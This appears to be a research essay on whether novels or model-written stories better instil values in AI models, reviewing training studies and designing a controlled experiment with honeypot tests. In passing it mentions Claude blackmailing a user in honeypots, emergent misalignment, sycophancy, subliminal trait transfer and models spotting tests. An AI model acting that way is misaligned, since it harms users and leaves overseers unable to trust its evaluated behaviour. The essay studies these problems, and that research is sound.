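An episode in *Les Misérables* shows what the logical check requires. Jean Valjean, a former convict living under a false name, is the mayor of a town that depends on his factory. A court is about to condemn another man in his place. Valjean can save the man by confessing or keep supporting the town by staying free, but he can't do both.

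The researchers also trained a second copy on dilemmas that a model had invented, so this is a rare direct comparison between human and model-written material. The scores for that copy are calculated from the differences they report:

| Measure | Before training | After dilemmas from novels | After invented dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | About 7.6% |
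| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% | About 48.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | About 11.8% |

Both copies became much more consistent, but the dilemmas from novels didn't clearly improve the model's judgement. The model was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. It also accepted a user's questionable assumptions slightly more often, in 7.5% of replies compared with 5.2%. On a test of identifying the morals of classical fables, its score fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

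De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute only the more direct advice to the novels, not the lower sycophancy. The copy trained on dilemmas from novels was less sycophantic than the one trained on invented dilemmas. But a third copy, trained on the same dilemmas from novels with the reward also shaping its private reasoning, was almost as sycophantic as the copy trained on invented ones.

Training on Hugo and Dostoevsky also made the model sound preachier. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Most of these changes were nearly as large after training on the invented dilemmas, so the reward was the main cause. Training on a subtle novel can still produce a preachy model if the training rewards confident verdicts.

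The invented dilemmas also scored higher than the ones from novels on one measure of variety and about the same on another. The sameness of model-written stories may therefore matter less when a developer asks only for a conflict between two duties.

These results don't rule out that novels could improve a model's judgement, because the training prompts contained extracted dilemmas instead of the novelists' prose. Hyperstition's retold novels also left out the original prose. The logical check treated both duties as absolute, so it couldn't represent one as more important than the other, whereas Hugo spends a long chapter on how Valjean weighs them during a sleepless night. The researchers also trained each version only once, on one small model.

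### Dark stories in a prompt

Stories in a model's prompt can affect it without any training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave ten models grim stories before asking them standard questions about right and wrong. Of the 300 stories, 100 described homicides adapted from real criminal cases, and 200 described everyday cruelty, deception and similar wrongs. On average, the models' accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, fell from 60% to 49% after the homicide stories.

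Models made more errors after training on stories told in the first person than on the same events told in the third person. The extra errors were mostly in ambiguous cases and in questions about vulnerable people. Some models became more tolerant of minor wrongs, while others started to condemn harmless behaviour.

The effect of a story in a prompt doesn't show that training on *Crime and Punishment* would corrupt a model. The story comes right before the question, and the model generates an answer that fits with it. The weights don't change, so the story's influence should end when the text is removed. In training, a novel is mixed with a vast amount of other text, and it changes the weights only by making its own words easier to predict. That change lasts, but it may affect the model's output only in situations like those in the book.

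The comparison also had no neutral or hopeful stories of the same length, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from the distraction of a long, irrelevant text. The stories weren't literary either, so they had nothing like the guilt that follows the murder in Dostoevsky's novel.

### Drawbacks and replies

Further training on human text can make an assistant worse even if the text isn't particularly wicked. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), researchers trained some models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and others on the same amount of text from Reddit. Both sets of models became less truthful and scored lower on a test of alignment. Novels might do less harm than Reddit posts. A developer could also add the novels before post-training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories, so that later stages could repair any damage.

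Fiction is also full of villains and hostile machines, and science fiction is one suspected source of Claude's blackmail. Developers can fairly easily filter out books with hostile machines, because most literary novels don't have any. Removing the villains would remove much of the moral interest too. The affinity effect gives some protection, since an assistant learns less from characters unlike itself, but it protects least against a charming and articulate villain, such as the child abuser who narrates Nabokov's *Lolita* and talks beautifully about his crimes. Yu and colleagues' results for first-person stories suggest testing such books separately, although an effect in a prompt may not carry over to training.

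Few literary characters do anything like an assistant's job. Novels do include doctors, teachers, servants and confidants, and some examine the faults such work encourages. Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, serves a Nazi sympathiser faithfully for years and realises too late what he has lost through his loyalty. A human reader learns from this that perfect service can be a moral failure, but a model might learn Stevens's deference instead, just as it might learn deceit from Jeeves.

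Old books also contain the prejudices of their time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their dilemmas may carry nineteenth-century views of class, gender and religion. Frazier and colleagues used only comic strips from 1995 onwards, and cut *Plotto* from 1,462 plot events to 900 because some were openly racist or misogynistic. A filter like that would ruin *Huckleberry Finn* by removing the bad morals that Huck has to overcome. A developer could instead keep the whole book and add its date and some criticism, which might teach the model to connect the prejudice with its period. Nobody has tested whether this works for values.

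Choosing recent novels would avoid many of these prejudices but raise copyright problems. Elkins summarises two American cases. In one, a court held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but didn't extend this to Anthropic's pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works. The settlement still needed final approval in July 2026. In the other, Meta won part of its case, but the court said its reasoning was limited to the evidence before it. Buying a thousand novels would cost a large developer almost nothing, so copyright is mainly an obstacle to using novels on the scale of Books3. Other countries may decide the question differently.

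The most serious practical objection is that novels contain little moral content per token. The four novels in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment total about 1.1 million words, and the extraction found roughly one dilemma every 6,000 words. *Pride and Prejudice* supplied about twice as many per page as *Les Misérables*. The model may have missed many dilemmas, and a novel's moral content isn't confined to them. But an XXF story of about 6,000 words would illustrate three principles, and even those stories worked poorly in Geodesic's test.

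Developers could raise the density by training on selected passages. Roland and So's method ranks passages by how much easier they become to predict after training on fiction, so no model has to judge which ones are moral. It might help find suitable passages, because those it ranked highest were nearly all turning points involving several people. But excerpts lose whatever depends on the rest of the book. A collection of turning points would probably include the letter Huck writes and tears up, but it might leave out the nights when Jim stood Huck's watch for him, which are the reason Huck tears it up.

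## How could one test whether human or model-written stories teach values better?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that trained matched models on either human or model-written stories and compared their behavior. Such a study is feasible, but it would need careful controls because human and model-written stories differ in several ways at once. Most of the money would go to human writers, who would cost about $2 million for as much text as there is in Anthropic's stories about psychologically healthy AIs.

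A few teams have trained models on human fiction for other purposes. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, taught a model to expand a prompt into plans and then into the text of a human-written book, and report that its prose sounded less like an assistant's after training. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on individual authors' books to see how well it could write. Researchers could easily run a honeypot evaluation on these models. But they would also need a matching model trained on model-written fiction to tell whether a change in conduct came from the human authorship or from training on any fiction.

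### The nearest comparison

The closest experiment used harmful web pages instead of stories. It concerned emergent misalignment, the general malice that models can develop after training on insecure code or other narrow bad examples. Every dataset known to cause it was model-written, so Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether human writing could do it too:

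1. They looked for internal features that grow stronger when a model becomes malicious, and checked that strengthening them made a normal model misbehave.
2. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and cynical opinion posts.
3. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 documents and had a model write a user's question that each document could answer.
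4. They trained some models on these human-written documents, with the web clutter removed. They trained others on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration.

The human-written documents made at most 4.6% of a model's answers misaligned, and that model gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini's versions, the same model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini started from random web pages instead, the misaligned share was 4.0%, so the harmful content mattered.

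This might mean that human writing has less influence on an assistant, but the incoherent answers suggest that the format confused the models, since a web page is a strange reply to a question. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o-mini comes from a different family from the models that learned from its text. Vetter and colleagues suggest having people write the questions and answers as well, which would separate the effect of format from that of authorship. A test of stories can avoid the problem by presenting every story as a plain document.

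### Four explanations for a difference

If a model trained on human stories blackmails Kyle less often than one trained on model-written stories, the moral texture that the critics would credit is only one possible explanation. The human stories might have devoted more of their words to choices and the reasons for them. Their characters might have been more like an assistant, in which case the affinity effect would make the model copy them more. Or the model-written stories might have come from a model related to the student and passed on an unwanted trait through subliminal learning, which can't happen with human stories.

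Each of these factors could also favour the model-written stories, which might be denser in moral content, feature helpful AIs, or come from a well-behaved model related to the one being trained. A simple comparison of novels with Anthropic's stories would therefore be hard to interpret, whichever did better.

### Writing the stories

A full design would use three kinds of writer: people, a model from the same family as the model being trained, and a model from another family. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made a similar comparison by having three models write documents to the same template. For each kind of writer, the moral would be stated or unstated and the protagonist would be a human or an AI, giving twelve sets of stories. Each set would contain 30 million tokens, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The researchers would train a separate copy of the same base model on each mixture,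 then give all the copies the same chat training.

Human writers and models should work from the same briefs, each giving the characters, the opening situation and what the protagonist finally does. For example, a bookkeeper who deals with a bakery only by email makes a mistake, the owner blames someone else for the missing money, and the bookkeeper eventually owns up. The brief has to fix the outcome because human writers more often create morally mixed heroes, whose misdeeds a student model might copy. It should leave open what the bookkeeper loses by owning up and how long the bookkeeper puts it off, because the story's texture would come from those choices.

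Each story can supply two versions, one with a stated moral and one without. Editors can add a moral to each human story that lacks one and cut it from each model-written story that has one, leaving the plot alone, much as *Story Imprinting* kept the dialogue fixed and varied the narration. The editors should be people, since a model might bring its own habits into the human stories. Reading a 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes, so editing 4,500 of them would take at least 1,500 hours. Any edit could make a story clumsier. To control for this, the editors could put a sentence about something harmless, such as the weather, where the other version has its moral.

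Editing could also test whether it matters that the protagonist is an AI. The bookkeeper appears only in emails, so changing a few sentences would turn her into one. But a polite human bookkeeper who answers emails already resembles an assistant. To test the effect of resemblance more broadly, one could compare two additional sets of model-written stories, one about courteous advisers and the other about brusque people who advise nobody.

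The design also needs neutral stories, in which nobody faces a moral choice. In one, the bookkeeper might trace the missing money to a faulty cash drawer. These stories would show how much training on any fiction changes a model, a control that Kutasov and colleagues' experiments lacked. They can also reveal subliminal learning. If a model related to the student model writes them with Claude's constitution in its instructions, and the student behaves better after training, the plots can't be the reason. Another set of stories should show AIs behaving badly, because OpenAI found that documents about bad AIs also improved some scores.

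Human and model-written sets with the same number of tokens can still differ in density, the share of sentences that concern a choice or its reasons. Readers could mark these sentences, and the researchers could then select stories so that both sets have the same share. To test the effect of density directly, a model could write one set of 5,000-word stories and another of 1,000-word stories from the same kind of brief. The second set would have five times as many stories in the same number of tokens.

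### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if only one of the four explanations were true:

| Comparison | Moral texture | Density | Resemblance to the assistant | Shared lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories against stories by an unrelated model, matched for density and characters | Human stories teach better | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Human stories with a moral added, against the originals | No difference, or worse if preaching spoils them | Very slightly better | No difference | No difference |
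| Model-written stories with the moral removed, against the originals | Little difference, because cutting a lesson adds no mixed motives or costs | Very slightly worse | No difference | No difference |
| AI protagonists against human ones | No difference | No difference | AI protagonists teach better | No difference |
| Short model-written stories against long ones | Short stories teach no better, and perhaps worse | Short stories teach better | No difference | No difference |
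| Stories by the student's relative against stories by an unrelated model | No difference | No difference | No difference | The results differ |

More than one of the four explanations could be partly right. The crossed design would show how much each contributes, and it could also show that all four are incomplete. A 60-word moral makes a 5,000-word story only 1.2% longer, so density can't explain a large change in results when editors add or remove one. A large improvement from adding morals would mean that stating them helps in itself, as the results with chat transcripts suggest. Human stories with morals added might then do best, and neither the critics nor the developers would be entirely right.

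The first comparison works only if the human stories have more texture. Commissioned stories might not, since writers who know the purpose may write neat moral tales. Researchers could check this before training by using Russell and colleagues' questions about mixed motives and stated themes.

### Tempting the models

The obvious measure is a set of honeypot evaluations, which need to be out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the stories). When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios similar to their honeypots, its score improved on the honeypots but not on a broader automated audit. If the stories are about bookkeepers and nurses, the honeypots could involve sabotaging research or faking a safety report.

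The tests should also vary how much the AI stands to lose by behaving well. Baines and colleagues did this in their shipping game by steadily raising the price of the crew that the charter favoured. A model trained on the charter and then on compatible examples kept choosing that crew as the price rose. When 2% of the examples broke the charter to save money, the model abandoned the charter much faster as the price rose. In a honeypot, an AI that refuses to cheat could lose a single task, a whole project or its own existence. If texture matters, a model trained on stories where good people suffer for their choices should keep behaving well at higher stakes than one trained on stories where honesty is always rewarded.

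Honeypots are a poor measure of judgement. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI warns that training on documents about AI conduct could make models better at spotting tests. There may be little room for improvement too, since Claude Opus 4.5 already scored 0%, the best possible result, on Anthropic's honeypots. The experiment should therefore start from a base model and use only light chat training.

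Researchers should repeat the tests after reinforcement learning. In one of Baines and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on the charter and then on example answers followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. When reinforcement learning replaced the example answers and the models answered without reasoning first, the gap was only 8 points. A difference between human and model-written stories might similarly shrink before the model is released.

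### Noticing what nobody points out

Critics would expect texture to matter most for moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what is morally relevant in a situation. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test of this ability with 1,000 short cases about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty. A model lists the morally relevant features of each case twice, once from a plain version and once from a version with added clutter, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A program then compares the meaning of the two lists. The clutter often changed how many features the eight models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

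The test needs no human answers, so it is easy to run on many models. But it measures whether a model ignores irrelevant details, so a model that overlooks the same thing both times still scores well. It also prompts models directly for moral features, whereas users usually want help with something else. All eight models scored above the similarity threshold, so the test might not distinguish between models trained on different stories.

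A better test for this purpose would hide the moral detail in an ordinary request. A user might ask an assistant to shorten an email to the bakery's staff. In half of the emails, one line mentions that the owner has docked Ines's pay for money that went missing before her first shift. The score could be:

sensitivity = share of emails with the detail where the model raises it − share of emails without it where the model raises a similar worry

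A model that mentions the problem in 40% of the emails that have it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others scores 30 points. A model that mentions it in 90% and raises a false alarm in 85% scores only 5. Subtracting false alarms matters because stories full of moral lessons might teach a model to see moral problems everywhere. The score only measures whether a model notices the problem, though, and a model could mention Ines's pay and then give the owner bad advice about it.

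### Looking for a third option

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tests another ability that good novels might teach, that of finding options beyond the two a dilemma presents. About half of its 307 dilemmas are adapted from film plots, and the rest are about choices that an AI might face. Each dilemma comes with two original options, a compromise that keeps something important from both, and a reframing that changes the problem, for example by bringing in a person whom neither option considered. Someone torn between a sick parent and a job abroad might take the job for six months (a compromise) or ask what the parent wants (a reframing). Huck's smallpox story is also a third option, because he neither hands Jim over nor admits to hiding him.

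With all four options available, both people and models often chose the compromise. But the 15 models seemed to favour model-written alternatives. They chose one of the two alternatives 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them and 41% when people had, compared with 62% and 60% for human participants. This doesn't prove bias, because GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas, but it suggests that a student model trained on model-written stories might score well simply because it favours the way models write.

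It would be safer to have each student write its own alternatives and ask people to judge them. Choi and colleagues also tried this with three existing models, whose alternatives generally beat the human ones but tended to be less practical. Another limitation is that some dilemmas have no good third option. Jean Valjean, for example, must either confess or let another man be condemned. A model that always finds a compromise may be avoiding the choice.

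### Blind judges

Human judges could compare the student models' advice on realistic dilemmas without knowing which model wrote each reply. They can notice things automatic tests would miss, such as tact or a failure to understand what someone is worried about. The judges might include social workers or hospital chaplains, who have seen how such advice turns out.

But judges see the advice and not its consequences, and they may prefer replies that are fluent, familiar or close to their own views. They may also not be doing the judging themselves. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 90% of responses to online surveys may be fraudulent or otherwise inauthentic. Judges should therefore work under supervision, or at least on a system that blocks AI tools.

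The researchers should name one main measure before they start. With four independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 19% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

### How many trials?

Suppose the model trained on one set of stories misbehaves in 20% of honeypots and the other in 15%. The number of independent trials needed for each model is approximately:

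n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With rates of 0.20 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 trials. A fall from 20% to 10% would need only about 200. Anthropic's stories had effects that large, but both groups here would be trained on stories, so the difference between them will probably be smaller.

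The trials have to be independent, but repeated answers to the same question are correlated. Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions, which is much less informative than one answer to each of 240 questions. If answers to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, then 900 answers to 30 scenarios give about as much information as 230 independent answers. Giving every model the same scenarios recovers some of the lost precision, but writing several hundred scenarios is better.

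Chance also affects training. Two models trained on identical stories can behave differently because the stories came in a different order, which depends on a random starting number called the seed. Nobody knows how much the results would vary between seeds here, but suppose the misbehaviour rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the researchers trained one model on each set, the two would differ by more than 5 points almost a quarter of the time even if the stories were equally good. Running more trials on those two models wouldn't help, because it would only measure the accidental difference more precisely. Nine training runs for each set, with 500 trials per run, would restore 80% power.

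*Story Imprinting* used four seeds for each of its main datasets. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because pretraining is expensive, so chance may have affected their comparison of long stories with short documents.

The crossed design reduces the number of runs needed. Each kind of writer produces four of the twelve sets, so three runs per set give twelve runs per kind of writer, or 36 in all. The same runs also compare stated with unstated morals and human with AI protagonists. But detecting an interaction of the same size, such as stated morals that make model-written stories more effective and human ones less effective, takes about four times as many runs.

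Computing power wouldn't be a serious obstacle for a small model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 million tokens (half of them stories) takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed would need two hours. Chat training or a larger model would add to this.

### What the stories would cost

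A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 30 million tokens is about 22.5 million words, or 4,500 stories of 5,000 words. If writers earn 10 cents a word, each story costs $500 and the set costs $2.25 million. That assumes editors turn the human protagonists into AIs. Commissioning separate stories about AIs would double the cost, and a full set of neutral stories by people would add another $2.25 million.

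Model-written stories are thousands of times cheaper than human-written ones. Russell and colleagues spent $4,400 on 51,336 model-written stories, including the prompts and the analysis, which is less than 9 cents a story. At that rate, 4,500 stories would cost under $400.

The human stories should come from many writers, or the experiment might measure the outlook of a few. With 300 writers, each would be paid $7,500 for 15 stories, which together would be about as long as a short novel. Some writers might be tempted to have a model write their stories. Russell and colleagues mention that a detector flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. Having writers use software that records each draft would make cheating harder, and detectors could catch some of the cheating that remained.

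### Books the model has already read

Using existing fiction would save most of this money, but a model has probably already been trained on much of it, including the Books3 stories in *StoryScope*. A model that has already learned from a story will predict it well, so training on it again will change the weights less. The human stories could then do worse in the comparison simply because both models had already learned from them.

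New stories can also differ in predictability. Model-written stories tend to follow familiar plots, so a student model may learn little from each one. Surprising human stories may change its weights more, for better or worse. Researchers should measure the student's average loss on every set before training. They can then compare the human moral stories with the human neutral ones, which should be about equally surprising.

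Another advantage of commissioned stories over classics is that no critic or study guide has explained them. If the student learns something that such a story never states, it must have learned it from the story itself.

Stories from old magazines that nobody has digitised might be a cheaper source. No model could have trained on them or written them, though researchers would need permission for those still in copyright, and the stories' outcomes wouldn't follow a brief. Researchers could also use Olmo as the student and search its public training data for each story.

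### Smaller versions

People could write 500 stories of 1,000 words each for $50,000. This might be enough to change a model that has already had its chat training, since *Story Imprinting* changed GPT-4.1's behaviour with 100 sabotage stories among 6,000. But stories this short would be a poor test of what novels offer. Huck tears up his letter because of many nights on the raft, and a 1,000-word story has no room for them. If the human stories did no better than the model-written ones, critics could fairly say the human stories were too short.

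Existing collections could supply material for a pilot. *Narrative Flattening*, by Li and colleagues, used 230 stories that 28 recruited writers wrote from prompts. Models could write to the same prompts, which would give researchers matched pairs at little cost. However, 230 stories are very few, and the prompts weren't designed to produce moral choices. The same study's *New Yorker* stories are more plentiful and more literary, but they date from 1945 to 2019, so the student model may already have been trained on many of them.

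It may be best to start with a version of the test that uses only model-written stories. For a few thousand dollars in writing costs, plus the editors' time, a team could compare stated with unstated morals, short stories with long ones, human with AI protagonists, and related with unrelated model writers. It could begin with the forty thousand stories described in *Special Persona Training*, which are free to download. This version could show how large these effects are, and therefore how many human stories a team would need to buy to detect an additional effect of texture, though it couldn't show whether people write better training data.
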